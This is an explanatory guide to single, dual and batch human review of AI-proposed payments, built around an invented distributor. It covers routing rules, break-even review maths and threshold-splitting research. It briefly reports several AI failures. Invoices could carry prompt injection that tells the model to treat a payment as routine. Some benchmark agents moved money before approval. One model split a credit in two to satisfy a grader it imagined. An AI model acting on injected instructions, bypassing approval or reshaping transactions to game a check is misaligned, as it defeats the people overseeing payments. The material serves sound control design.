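# Human approval of financial transactions proposed by AI: single, dual and batch review

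## How payments are approved, and what changes when AI proposes them

When a company pays a supplier or records a cost in its accounts, one person normally prepares the transaction and another approves it. Some companies now use AI systems to prepare transactions. The system reads the invoice, works out what the company owes and drafts the payment or accounting entry. A person then decides whether to approve it.

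A proposal is a payment or ledger entry that an AI system has prepared but that has not yet taken effect. The ledger is the company's master record of its accounts. The approver is the person with authority to let the proposal take effect, and release is the step at which money leaves the account or the entry posts to the ledger.

Few companies can review every proposal with equal care, so they sort proposals into tiers. Under single approval, one person reviews and decides on each proposal. Dual approval requires two different people to approve a proposal before release. Batch approval accepts a whole group of proposals based on a person's review of a random sample. If a rule, an anomaly test or the model's own low confidence flags a proposal, it is treated as an exception, and a person reviews it individually outside the batch.

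Larkfield, an invented distributor of kitchen equipment, has an AI system that proposes 10,000 payments a month, an average of 500 on each of 20 working days.

| Amount | Form of review | Proposals a month | Proposals a working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $2,000 | Batch | 8,000 | 400 |
| $2,000 to $50,000 | Single | 1,800 | 90 |
| Above $50,000 | Dual | 200 | 10 |

Suppose it takes five minutes to review one proposal properly. Reviewing all 10,000 once would take about 833 hours a month, which is full-time work for five people. If Larkfield reviews only the upper two tiers individually, with two people checking each of the largest items, it needs about 183 hours, plus time for the batch samples and exceptions. Most of the 8,000 small proposals then take effect without anyone having looked at them.

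### From purchase order to release

Larkfield's warehouse needs 200 steel shelves, so a buyer sends the supplier a purchase order for them at $46 each, or $9,200 in total. The order fixes the price and quantity before any bill exists. When the delivery comes, warehouse staff count 190 shelves and record that number in a goods receipt. A few days later, the supplier sends an invoice for 200 shelves and $9,200.

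Matching means comparing these three documents. Here the price agrees but the quantity doesn't, because the supplier has billed Larkfield $460 for ten shelves it never received. Companies usually accept small differences, but $460 is beyond Larkfield's tolerance, so a clerk calls the supplier, who issues a credit note. Larkfield now owes $8,740.

The AI system picks the ledger account for the purchase and prepares the payment proposal, with the amount, the due date, the supplier's bank details and the supporting documents. At $8,740, the proposal goes to one approver. She checks that the documents support the payment, that the bank account belongs to the supplier and that Larkfield has not already paid the bill. Once she approves, the payment system releases the payment, which means it sends the instruction to the bank. At the end of the month, somebody compares the bank statement with the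 ledger.

Matching covers much of the checking, but rent, tax, customer refunds and month-end adjustments often have no purchase order or goods receipt to match. Matching also tests only whether documents agree with one another. If the buyer typed the wrong price into the order and the supplier billed that price, the documents match even though the amount is wrong.

### The controls around an approval

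Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person or system can both originate and approve a transaction. A clerk who can add a supplier, enter its invoice and approve the payment can pay himself through a fake supplier. If different people handle those steps, he needs an accomplice to steal this way, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

An AI system that drafts payments must have no power to approve them. A similar separation applies to the people who configure the system. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a body of five accounting, finance and audit associations that publishes a general framework for internal control. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends separating the ability to change an AI system's settings from the authority to approve or review its output. For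 example, if a confidence setting determines which entries post without review, anyone who can lower it can in effect approve a class of entries in advance.

A delegated approval limit is the largest payment a person may approve. A board cannot sign every payment, so it delegates authority, perhaps up to $10,000 to a department manager and $500,000 to the finance director. An approval threshold is the amount above which a transaction falls under a stricter tier, whoever approves it. At Larkfield, a payment above $50,000 needs a second approver, and both approvers need personal limits that cover it.

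The approval threshold is different from materiality, a financial auditing concept with which it is sometimes confused. An error is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably influence people who rely on the company's accounts. Suppose Larkfield's auditor sets the materiality level at $600,000. A $60,000 payment needs two approvers, although an error of that size would be far below that level. But 400 wrong payments of $1,500 add up to $600,000, and none is large enough to go to an individual approver. That is 5 percent of one month's batch tier.

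Approval before release is a preventive control because it stops an error from taking effect. Detective controls, such as the month-end bank comparison, find errors afterwards. That may be soon enough for a ledger entry, which the accountant can reverse, but money is harder to recover once it is in a stranger's bank account.

Detective controls also catch missing entries, which approvers cannot catch because those entries are never proposed. In one of COSO's case examples, an AI process booked expected expenses based on the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process missed the change and failed to record the expense for the months without an invoice. Staff noticed the omission when they compared actual and expected figures at month-end, and it contributed to an adjustment the following month.

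### What an AI proposer changes

The first change is in volume. A clerk can enter only so many payments in a day, which also limits how many the approver has to review. An AI system removes that limit, but the approver can still review only so many.

AI systems also make different errors from people. A clerk's mistake often looks like a mistake, such as a transposed digit or a blank field, while an AI system's wrong proposal may come with the right supplier name, a tidy calculation and a persuasive explanation. COSO notes that generative AI is probabilistic and can be "confidently wrong", and concludes that controls should treat its outputs as claims that need validation.

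*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on month-end accounting work and examined 74 failures by the best three. None of the 74 was a failure to operate the software. Reasoning errors made up between 59 and 79 percent of each model's failures. The models repeatedly found the correct documents, often got the intermediate figures right, and then applied the wrong basis or the wrong authority. In one case, Claude Fable 5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written authorisation and released a restricted balance of $15,000. An approver who checked only that a supporting document existed would have missed the error.

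An AI system with one bad rule makes the same mistake wherever the rule applies, whereas different clerks make different mistakes. COSO warns that automation scales errors along with efficiency, and says controls should keep a small error from becoming systemic. In one of its examples, a freight carrier changed its data format and the fuel surcharge disappeared from downstream cost reports. At Larkfield, a misread discount clause in one supplier's contract could put the same small error into every invoice from that supplier, and each would be well below $2,000.

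COSO's answer is human corroboration in proportion to risk. In choosing controls, an organisation should weigh the effect of a possible error, how fast the harm could spread and how hard the error would be to detect. That leaves the actual amount of review to each organisation. COSO's example of an AI system that matches accounting records does show what one such choice looks like: the system posts an entry by itself only if its confidence clears a tested threshold and no policy exception applies, and everything else goes to a person with enough context to judge it. Changing the threshold takes approval from several people and a sample check afterwards. (COSO separately defines when management relies on AI output as evidence for a financial-reporting control, which matters mainly to auditors.)

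### Bank-World and the fee charged twice

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, handle financial work from start to finish. Its 50 tasks take place in two simulated banks with customer records, agreements, policies and correspondence. In half the tasks, the agent gets one assignment and no further instruction from the user. In the other half, it works with a simulated manager who supplies information, grants or refuses approvals and sometimes changes his instructions. Four models (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol) each tried every task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts.

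To get a full pass, an agent had to meet every requirement that applied to the task. Full-pass rates ranged from 34 percent for Grok to 55 percent for Sol on the single assignments, and from 36.5 to 44 percent when the manager was involved. Many attempts failed because the agent did not finish the task. The graders accepted the agent's main decision in 574 of the single-assignment attempts, but in 173 of those the agent left required actions undone. Some agents also moved money before approval had arrived, which is an enforcement problem.

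These tasks are demanding, so the pass rates provide little evidence about routine invoices. The median reference solution for a single task opens 15 documents and makes 33 calls to the bank's software, whereas Larkfield's shelves needed only an order, a receipt and a bill. Rupawalla limits the findings to this set of tasks rather than banking work generally. The grading also calls for some caution because the two models that served as judges were among the four tested, although they agreed about 98 percent of the time on whether an attempt fully passed. The kinds of mistakes the models made are still relevant to an approver's work, and one task shows them especially well.

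A bank customer is due credits of $9,735.62 for return A and $6,479.31 for return B. The bank has already refunded $928.64 of return A. It charges processing fees of $137.80 on A and $206.40 on B. An agent can deduct the fees from the credits, or post the credits in full and charge the fees separately. Both methods leave the customer with the same amount. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agents deducted the fees and then charged them again.

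| Posting (USD) | Fees deducted from credits | Fees charged separately | Fees taken twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for return A | 8,669.18 | 8,806.98 | 8,669.18 |
| Fee on return A | 0.00 | −137.80 | −137.80 |
| Credit for return B | 6,272.91 | 6,479.31 | 6,272.91 |
| Fee on return B | 0.00 | −206.40 | −206.40 |
| Customer receives | 14,942.09 | 14,942.09 | 14,597.89 |

In 23 of the 27 attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short, as in the last column. In the other four, Grok also overlooked the earlier refund, so it credited the customer too much overall despite the double fee. All four models made the error, Opus least often, in five of its eight attempts.

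This is awkward for an approver because each line in the last column is correct on its own. The credits are correct net figures and the fees are what the bank charges, so the error exists only in the combination. Under Larkfield's thresholds, the two credits would go to a single approver and the two fees, both far below $2,000, would go into the day's batch, so two people could each review their part properly and the customer would still lose $344.20.

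Checking totals does not always catch errors either. In another task, Rupawalla had the agents divide assets among three business partners. Gemini and Grok got it wrong in 15 of their 16 attempts, each time overpaying one partner by $165 at the expense of the other two. The cash paid out still added up to the correct $40,000.

Agreement between two AI models is some evidence that a proposal is right, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because models can make the same mistake. COSO lists cross-checking between independent models among the ways AI can help to control AI. In the same results, this check would probably have worked on the task with the three partners, because Opus and Sol divided the money correctly every time. It would have failed on a task about paying suppliers from a credit facility. The customer had $7,686.22 left to draw, but 31 of the 32 attempts, across all four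 models, instructed payments of $19,000, the figure an agent reaches if it forgets to subtract the $11,313.78 the customer had already borrowed. The remaining attempt instructed $24,200. Benchek and colleagues also found pairs of models making the same mistake on the same task, in one instance posting an incorrect cost variance taken from the same source.

### How accurate is AI on ordinary bookkeeping?

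Month-end accounting is closer to Larkfield's daily business than bank settlements are. *APEX-Accounting*, which the data company Mercor built with the finance-software company Ramp, tests models on 160 tasks such as reconciling accounts and posting bills. The best model met 56.4 percent of the grading criteria overall and 58.6 percent on the tasks that involved posting or updating transactions. No model got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks entirely right in all eight tries. That matters to anyone thinking of removing the approver, but the tasks were deliberately hard, chosen from groups on which three leading models had scored badly. The designers also left out any task that called for a human in the loop, so a model could not earn credit by asking a question when the documents were unclear.

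Models score higher on simpler questions. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* describes a test of general-purpose models against a prepared chart of accounts, with a fixed answer key. The top score was 77.3 percent, by ChatGPT 5.4, which is already several releases behind the models in Bank-World.

Field evidence is more encouraging, though it covers something slightly different. For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) worked with a company that sells AI accounting software, surveying 277 accountants and analysing hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, accountants who used the software closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, kept ledgers with 12 percent more detail, and moved about 8.5 percent of their time from data entry to other work such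 as quality assurance.

None of those figures is an error rate. A ledger can be completed quickly and in detail and still have costs in the wrong accounts. The firms also chose to use AI, as Choi and Xie acknowledge, and may have been better organised to begin with. The researchers planned an experiment with about 300 accountants, some working with AI and some without, partly to address this problem.

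In the field study, accountants tended to follow the software's suggestions even when it was unsure how to classify a transaction and suggested diverging categories, MIT Sloan reports. Stanford's business school reports that senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more inclined to accept the output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain. Because the entries in those firms' books reflect the work of both the AI and its reviewers, their accuracy cannot be credited to the AI alone.

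Larkfield most needs to know what share of its routine proposals are wrong before anyone reviews them, and that figure has to come from its own records. If 1 percent are wrong and the error rate is the same in every tier, the AI system produces 100 wrong proposals a month: 80 in the batch tier, 18 that go to a single approver and two that need a second signature. At 5 percent, the batch tier alone would contain 400.

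## How a proposal is assigned to a level of review

Larkfield's thresholds sort proposals by amount alone. They put a $900 payment in the batch whether it goes to a supplier Larkfield has used for ten years or to a bank account it has never paid. The amount limits how much Larkfield can lose on one payment, but it is a poor guide to whether the payment is wrong. Routing, the step that assigns each proposal to a tier, therefore begins with a few rules that apply whatever the amount.

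### The tests and their order

Suppose Larkfield runs five tests on every proposal. Each one sets the lowest tier that the proposal can go to.

| Order | Test | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First payment to this payee | Single |
| 2 | Bank details changed since the last payment | Dual |
| 3 | Irreversible payment method | Single |
| 4 | Amount of the proposal | Batch below $2,000, single up to $50,000, dual above |
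| 5 | Total proposed to the payee over 30 days | Batch up to $10,000, single up to $50,000, dual above |

A new payee has no payment history to compare against, and its paperwork is weaker evidence than it used to be. In Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, Jonathan Marks, a forensic specialist at the accounting firm BDO, describes criminals who build complete supplier identities, with tax forms, an AI-generated website and sometimes a phone number answered by an AI voice agent. Marks also advises companies to look for suppliers that share a bank account with another supplier, a check that software can run as soon as someone adds a new supplier.

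A fraudster who can't get a fake supplier onto Larkfield's list may impersonate a real one and ask for the next payment to go to a different account. The invoice can be genuine, so matching it to the order and the goods receipt won't reveal the fraud. Someone has to confirm the change through a separate channel, for example by calling the number Larkfield already had on file, because the number in the email announcing the change may well reach the fraudster. Larkfield requires two approvers when a supplier's account details have changed, so that whoever entered the new details can't release the payment alone.

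The payment method matters because it affects how easily Larkfield can reverse a mistake. Larkfield can dispute a card payment or stop a cheque that the payee hasn't cashed, but a wire transfer is usually final soon after the bank sends it. Sending hard-to-reverse payments to individual review works only if they are fairly rare. If Larkfield paid every supplier by wire, its whole batch tier would go to individual review.

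The amount comes next, followed by the payee's 30-day total, which is there to catch large purchases that arrive in small pieces.

### Why the strictest result wins

For example, a supplier that Larkfield has paid monthly for six years sends a $900 invoice with notice of a new bank account, and the AI system proposes a wire transfer. The new account requires dual approval and the wire requires single approval, while the amount and the 30-day total would both allow batch review. The proposal goes to dual approval because it is the strictest of these tiers.

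If a test could also lower the tier, the small amount or the six good years might cancel the warning about the account. But those six years are no evidence about an account that Larkfield has never paid, and a trusted supplier is a good target for impersonation. Taking the strictest result also means that nobody can weaken the review of a proposal by adding a test or changing the order of the tests. Larkfield still runs the payee tests first, because someone may have to phone the supplier before it makes sense to review anything else.

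Some payments are so predictable that reviewing each one seems wasteful. Larkfield's rent is $6,500 a month, so an approver looks at the same payment twelve times a year. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, security guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an alternative in which a reviewer approves a specific pattern once and later operations that fit it go ahead. For the rent, the approval would name the landlord, the bank account, the amount and an end date. A person still makes the decision, but in advance, and a payment that differs in any of those details goes back through the tests. For higher-risk operations, AWS would either rule out these standing approvals or have a person reconfirm them at intervals. It warns against open-ended approvals, such as one covering all future payments of a given type, because they in effect remove human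 oversight of those payments.

### Why ordinary software applies the tests

The AI system that drafts a payment should not also decide who reviews it, because a dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in the invoice for the model to treat the payment as routine. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and the Journal of Accountancy lists it among the risks of using AI agents to manage purchases and move money.

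AWS recommends using fixed rules in ordinary software to classify risk, and advises against relying on a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request. A model may offer an opinion, but the software has to check it against the rules.

The same separation helps catch unintentional errors. If the model confuses a new supplier with an existing one with a similar name, it may draft a payment to the wrong company and describe the payee as familiar. The routing software should take the payee, account and amount from the payment instruction and compare them with Larkfield's supplier records, ignoring the model's summary. Fixed rules also give the same result for the same payment, so Larkfield can test them on past payments before relying on them.

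Emily Nash-Walker of Tungsten Automation, which sells invoice automation, told the payments news site PYMNTS that she expects AI agents to take over work now done by rigid rules engines, provided that the agents' actions remain auditable and traceable. She is right that rules can be too rigid. None of Larkfield's five tests would flag a catering company's bill for forklift repairs, but a model might. However, reviewers can use an audit trail to explain a bad payment only after it has been made.

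Larkfield can let the model's judgment move a proposal to a stricter tier, but never to a looser one. Someone who fools the model gains nothing, because the fixed tests still apply. Low model confidence or an anomaly test can also raise the tier. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* describes similar current practice, in which software acts within limits set by people, and a person steps in for large payments, unfamiliar activity or conflicting information.

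Larkfield should limit how many proposals it sends to a higher level of review. AWS warns that routing every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. But AWS's baseline also puts financial transactions among the higher-risk operations that need stricter approval, and Larkfield approves 8,000 small payments a month based on a sample. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much a review costs and how much it saves.

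### The amount at which a review pays for itself

A review takes about the same time for a $20 payment as for a $20,000 one, but the loss it can prevent grows with the amount. Suppose a review takes five minutes of an employee's time, which costs Larkfield $5 at $60 an hour. Suppose also that 1 percent of proposals are wrong, that Larkfield permanently loses half the money it pays out wrongly, and that an approver stops 70 percent of the wrong proposals she examines.

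A $1,000 proposal with a 1 percent chance of being wrong puts an average of $10 at risk. Larkfield would get half of that back anyway, so the expected loss is $5. The approver prevents 70 percent of this loss, or $3.50. Since the review costs $5, it isn't worth doing. For a $2,000 proposal, the review saves $7 and is worth doing.

The break-even amount is the point at which the saving equals the cost:

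**Amount × error probability × unrecovered share × detection rate = review cost**

Dividing both sides by the three rates gives:

**Break-even amount = review cost ÷ (error probability × unrecovered share × detection rate)**

With Larkfield's figures, that is $5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.50 × 0.70), or about $1,430.

Larkfield's actual threshold of $2,000 is somewhat higher than the calculated one, but the difference costs little. Reviewing a $1,900 proposal would save $6.65 on average, so skipping the review loses $1.65 once the cost of the review is subtracted. The inputs to the calculation affect the threshold far more than rounding does.

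| Assumption changed | Break-even amount |
|---|---|
| None | $1,430 |
| 0.2 percent of proposals are wrong | $7,140 |
| 5 percent of proposals are wrong | $290 |
| Larkfield recovers nothing | $710 |
| The approver stops only 35 percent of wrong proposals | $2,860 |
| A wrong invoice overcharges by 5 percent, and Larkfield recovers half | $28,570 |

The last row changes the basic calculation's assumption that the full amount of a wrong payment is in error, as when the money goes to a stranger or Larkfield pays the same bill twice. The supplier of the 200 shelves overcharged by only $460 on $9,200, or 5 percent. If all errors were like that, Larkfield would permanently lose 2.5 percent of each wrong payment instead of 50 percent, and the break-even amount would be twenty times higher. So the company needs to know what kinds of errors it has as well as how many.

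The same arithmetic explains why the payee tests come before the amount. Suppose 5 percent of wire transfers to recently changed bank accounts are fraudulent and none of the money comes back. A single review is then worth its cost for transfers of about $143 or more. A second approver costs as much as the first but has fewer errors left to find, so the amount that justifies dual approval is higher.

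### What the formula leaves out

Waiting for an approver can also cost money. If a supplier offers a 2 percent discount for payment within ten days, missing the deadline on a $1,430 invoice costs $28.60, almost six times the cost of the review. AWS recommends a time limit on each request, after which it passes to another reviewer. If nobody answers, AWS says the safe fallback is typically to block the operation, which prevents an unapproved payment but still means the supplier is paid late.

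The formula also takes the error probability as fixed, but a dishonest supplier can choose how much to bill. If he learns that Larkfield individually reviews only payments of $2,000 or more, he has a good reason to bill $1,900. With any fixed threshold, the share of bad invoices just below it may then be much higher than the company-wide average that Larkfield used to set it.

Some harm has little to do with the amount paid. If Larkfield sends a $300 insurance premium to the wrong account, a warehouse may go uninsured. A small payment to a company under sanctions may be illegal. Larkfield needs more rules based on the payee for these cases, because adjusting the dollar threshold would not help.

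A review can also be worth more than the formula indicates, because the formula includes only the invoice under review. If an approver finds a misread discount clause on one invoice, Larkfield may then correct every other invoice under the same contract.

### Thirty invoices for one purchase

Splitting means dividing one purchase into parts so that each falls below a threshold. Suppose Larkfield buys $57,000 worth of display fittings. A single invoice for that amount would need two approvers, but the supplier sends 30 invoices for $1,900 each, and all of them go into the batch tier.

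Each invoice may look correct on its own, with real fittings, the right price and the supplier's own bank account. If one of the 30 is in the batch sample, a careful reviewer may find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is that there are 29 others. By the formula, Larkfield gives up about $50 in expected savings by leaving all 30 unreviewed, but it could lose $57,000 if the purchase is a fraud.

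The fifth test catches this with a rolling total. The software adds the amount of each new proposal to all payments proposed to the same payee in the previous 30 days, then compares the total with the $10,000 and $50,000 limits.

| Invoice | Payee's 30-day total | Tier by amount alone | Tier with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1,900 | Batch | Batch |
| 5th | $9,500 | Batch | Batch |
| 6th | $11,400 | Batch | Single |
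| 26th | $49,400 | Batch | Single |
| 27th | $51,300 | Batch | Dual |
| 30th | $57,000 | Batch | Dual |

An approver now reviews the sixth invoice. She needs to see the other five with it, including their dates and descriptions, because on its own it looks like an ordinary $1,900 bill. If the earlier invoices are still waiting in the batch, the software should remove them and send her all six together. If they have already been paid, Larkfield has spent at most $9,500 before anyone looked.

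The total has to include proposals still waiting. Otherwise a supplier could submit all 30 on the same morning, and the software would compare each with a total of zero. A rolling period works better than a calendar month. With monthly totals, 15 invoices on 31 March and 15 on 1 April would count as two purchases of $28,500, and neither would reach the dual tier. Suppliers that share a bank account should share a total, or a fraudster could spread the invoices over several names.

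A lower limit would catch the split sooner but would also flag more honest suppliers. Suppose a stationery company sends Larkfield 40 invoices a month for $150 each. With a $2,000 limit, the rolling total would cross the line at the 14th invoice and then settle at about $6,000, so from the second month on, all 40 harmless invoices would go to an approver. With the $10,000 limit, they all stay in the batch. For large regular suppliers, Larkfield can approve a higher total in advance, much as it does with the rent.

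A supplier can still avoid the limit by spreading out his invoices. Five invoices every 30 days come to $9,500, which is below the limit, so he could bill the full $57,000 in about six months. A second total over twelve months would catch this. Neither total would work against 30 unrelated payees with separate accounts, which is one reason the new-payee test matters.

Grouping proposals also helps reviewers catch honest errors. If the software grouped the credits and fees from the Bank-World returns task by customer, one reviewer would see all four lines together and have a fair chance of noticing the double charge.

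### Do people really stay below thresholds?

The best evidence on value thresholds comes from public procurement, where governments publish enough contracts for researchers to study. A Czech reform of July 2006 let officials choose which companies to invite (at least five), but only for contracts with an anticipated value below a new threshold. The officials estimated that value themselves.

In the draft conference paper *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, Palguta and Pertold (2015) examined more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. They grouped the contracts into value bands 250,000 koruna (about $12,500) wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands just below the threshold. They used the curve to estimate how many contracts those bands would hold if the threshold had no effect, and the actual numbers were much higher.

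Prices naturally collect at round numbers, which can make a smooth curve misleading, so Palguta and Pertold also compared the same bands before and after the reform. The estimates were smaller, but the clustering remained.

| Type of contract | Contracts in excess of the curve | Excess as a multiple of an average band | Increase in the last band after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 581 | 9.4 | 156 percent |
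| Goods | 282 | 2.0 | 113 percent |
| Services | 501 | 3.0 | 182 percent |

The excess contracts equaled about 11 percent of all contracts awarded under the simplified procedure. The cluster also stayed at the legal threshold as construction prices changed, which would be odd if the government had simply needed more projects of that size. The published version, *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017), reports that manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to companies that could hide their owners.

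That pattern is worrying, but the evidence from other countries is more mixed. Tas (2019) estimates that 10 to 13 percent of the European Union authorities he examined very probably kept cost estimates just below thresholds, and that contracts below the threshold cost 18 to 28 percent more where this was likely. In Italian public works, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial manipulation that reduced the number of bidders but had mixed effects on price discounts and positive effects on other outcomes. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found that US federal contracts also cluster at a threshold, and that contracts under more scrutiny performed worse afterwards. Some officials evidently stay below a threshold to avoid paperwork that isn't worth the trouble. A cluster of payments just below a threshold is therefore a good reason to examine them,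 but it doesn't prove fraud.

Not every cluster of amounts just below a threshold comes from splitting. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, distinguish dividing a contract into parts from lowering its value. They looked for splits in Colombia by finding contracts from the same buyer with similar dates, types, values and durations. Lowering the value was the main method at the smaller threshold, while splitting seemed to be more important at the larger one. A rolling total can catch only the splits. This matters less than it might seem for payments, because a supplier who cuts a $2,100 bill to $1,950 loses $150 unless he bills it later, and the rolling total would then include it.

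Procurement officials were avoiding tendering rules, so the size of these effects may not carry over to invoices. US government purchase cards, which let employees buy small items directly up to a limit on each purchase, are a closer comparison. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), from the inspector general of the US National Archives, describes an employee with a $5,000 limit who paid one merchant $3,209.77 and then, a minute later, $2,584.94. Both charges related to a single truck shipment, and the merchant had invoiced them together. The inspector general had already reported split purchases in 2019, and the recommendations from that audit were still open in August 2025.

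An audit at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives a better idea of how well a total works as a test. The department's inspector general searched 38,192 card transactions for purchases by one cardholder from one supplier on one day that together exceeded $3,000, and found 5,641 potential splits (VA OIG, *Review of Potential Inappropriate Split Purchasing at VA New Jersey Health Care*, 2016). Auditors checked the documents for a random sample of 76 and confirmed 64, or 84 percent. They estimated that there were about 4,750 improper splits worth $8.9 million over 18 months. The review itself found no fraud, but the hospital system had just had a criminal case over card abuse, so a company with better habits should expect more false alarms.

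VA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) reports a similar search across the whole department. Using a $10,000 limit, it flagged 12,144 potential splits worth over $188 million, or 0.73 percent of card transactions and 3.43 percent of the money. Nobody checked these individually, and the search didn't require the purchases to come from the same supplier, so the number of real splits could be considerably lower.

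People who split purchases were often not trying to steal. In New Jersey, ten cardholders said they knew the policy, and eight of them split purchases anyway. VA OIG's *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (2018) found that cardholders made 178 split purchases worth about $425,000 while following guidance from their own accounting department that contradicted federal rules.

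Approvers may not notice split purchases either. VA OIG's *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards at Veterans Integrated Service Network* (2017) found 18 split purchases of restroom supplies, worth about $73,000, after a supply contract had expired. It reports that the approving officials did not question them because they looked like the routine purchases made for years. A same-day total might also miss purchases spread over time, so Larkfield uses totals over 30 days and a year.

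### An agent that split a credit

An AI system can split a transaction for reasons that no supplier or employee would have. While Rupawalla was developing Bank-World, one trial run required a bank to credit a customer with $204. Gemini considered a single credit, but in its reasoning it imagined a grader who "must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one". It posted credits of $121 and $83, though nothing in the customer's instructions called for two.

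Rupawalla notes that both ways of paying were economically valid, and the customer got the right amount. No approval threshold was involved, and one run can't show how often this happens. But the run shows a model changing the form of a transaction to satisfy a requirement it had made up. If a model did the same with a $2,400 supplier payment, it might propose two payments of $1,200, and both would go into Larkfield's batch tier even though no one intended to avoid a review.

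The 30-day total would miss that pair unless the supplier had already billed more than $7,600. Larkfield can catch such splits by also adding up all proposals that cite the same invoice or purchase order and routing them by their combined amount. The two halves would then count as one $2,400 payment and go to a single approver, whatever the model's reason for splitting it.

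## Single approval: what one reviewer does and how much one reviewer catches

The calculation behind Larkfield's $2,000 threshold relied on a guess that an approver stops 70 percent of the wrong proposals she examines. The actual rate depends on what she compares, what the screen shows her and how many proposals she has already looked at that day.

### One review from start to finish

In the shelves example, the AI system proposes to pay the supplier $8,740 and attaches the purchase order, the goods receipt, the invoice and the credit note. The approver compares each part of the proposal with a document or record that the AI system did not write.

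| Part of the proposal | Proposed | Where the approver checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $46 a shelf | Purchase order |
| Quantity | 190 shelves | Goods receipt |
| Amount due | $8,740 | Invoice, less the credit note |
| Bank account | Supplier's usual account | Larkfield's supplier records |
| Earlier payment | None | Payment history |
| Ledger account | Warehouse equipment | List of accounts |

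The first three checks are quick if the documents are side by side on the screen. The invoice can't confirm the bank account, because a fraudster who sends a fake invoice prints his own account number on it. The reviewer searches the payment history for the same invoice number and for the same amount under a slightly different number.

She then has four choices. If she approves the payment, it goes to release. If she rejects it, she records a reason, such as a duplicate bill, so that whoever maintains the AI system can look for the same mistake elsewhere.

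Her third choice is to amend the proposal. If she changes $9,200 to $8,740 and approves the new figure herself, she has both originated and approved the payment. Larkfield's software therefore treats an amended proposal as a new one, runs the routing tests again and sends it to a different approver.

The approver can also escalate the decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", an unsure approver has to guess, and approving usually causes her less immediate trouble.

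An AI system may resubmit a rejected payment with a new description, and the next approver won't know about the rejection unless the software links the two attempts. The software should also limit the number of attempts. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a similar limit. After its automated safety checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

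When the approver is on holiday, a named deputy takes over. The deputy needs a personal limit that covers the payment and must have had no part in preparing it. If staff share a password instead, Larkfield can't tell who made the decision. A request that nobody answers in time expires and the payment stays blocked, as AWS recommends. A renewed request should get a fresh review, because the supplier may have issued a credit note or changed banks in the meantime.

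### Reading the summary or checking the documents

An AI system can also write a short summary of each proposal. Suppose that, before the credit note arrived, the summary for the shelves had been "200 shelves at $46, price agrees with order, $9,200 due". The arithmetic is right, the price matches the order, and the invoice also lists 200 shelves and $9,200. Only the goods receipt, which lists 190 shelves, shows that the amount is wrong. The approver needs to see whichever document could contradict the proposal, and that isn't always the invoice.

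COSO makes a similar distinction in its guidance on AI and internal control. In one example, the AI matches entries to supporting documents and management approves the posting using only the AI's output, so the approval adds very little new information. In the other, a person repeats the match, for all items or a sample, before approving.

A persuasive summary can also do harm. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations from Claude Code's automated checker so that the agent could not argue the checker into a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checker performed worse on a test of overreaching actions when it could read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's software calls. The checker is a model, so this is only indirect evidence about people, but Larkfield could easily put the summary below the documents or show it only on request.

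Some explanations are worth keeping. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, reviews earlier research on people who get advice from AI. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link from "190 received" to the right line of the goods receipt makes checking easier, unlike a paragraph about why the payment is reasonable.

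### What the detection rate measures

The detection rate is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer stops among those the reviewer examines:

**Detection rate = wrong proposals stopped ÷ wrong proposals examined**

If 1 percent of the 1,800 proposals in Larkfield's single tier are wrong, the approver sees 18 wrong ones a month. If she catches 70 percent of them, she stops 12 or 13 and releases the other five or six.

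The approval rate is much easier to count, but it reveals little about how many errors a reviewer catches. If 1 percent of proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent and one who never looked would approve 100 percent. Supplier complaints are also an incomplete measure, because an overpaid supplier may not complain.

An approver can also reject correct proposals. If she rejects 2 percent of the 1,782 correct ones, she raises about 36 false alarms a month, almost three times the number of real errors she stops. Each false alarm delays a payment. After enough of them, she may start to approve proposals she has doubts about.

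### Reliance on the AI's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

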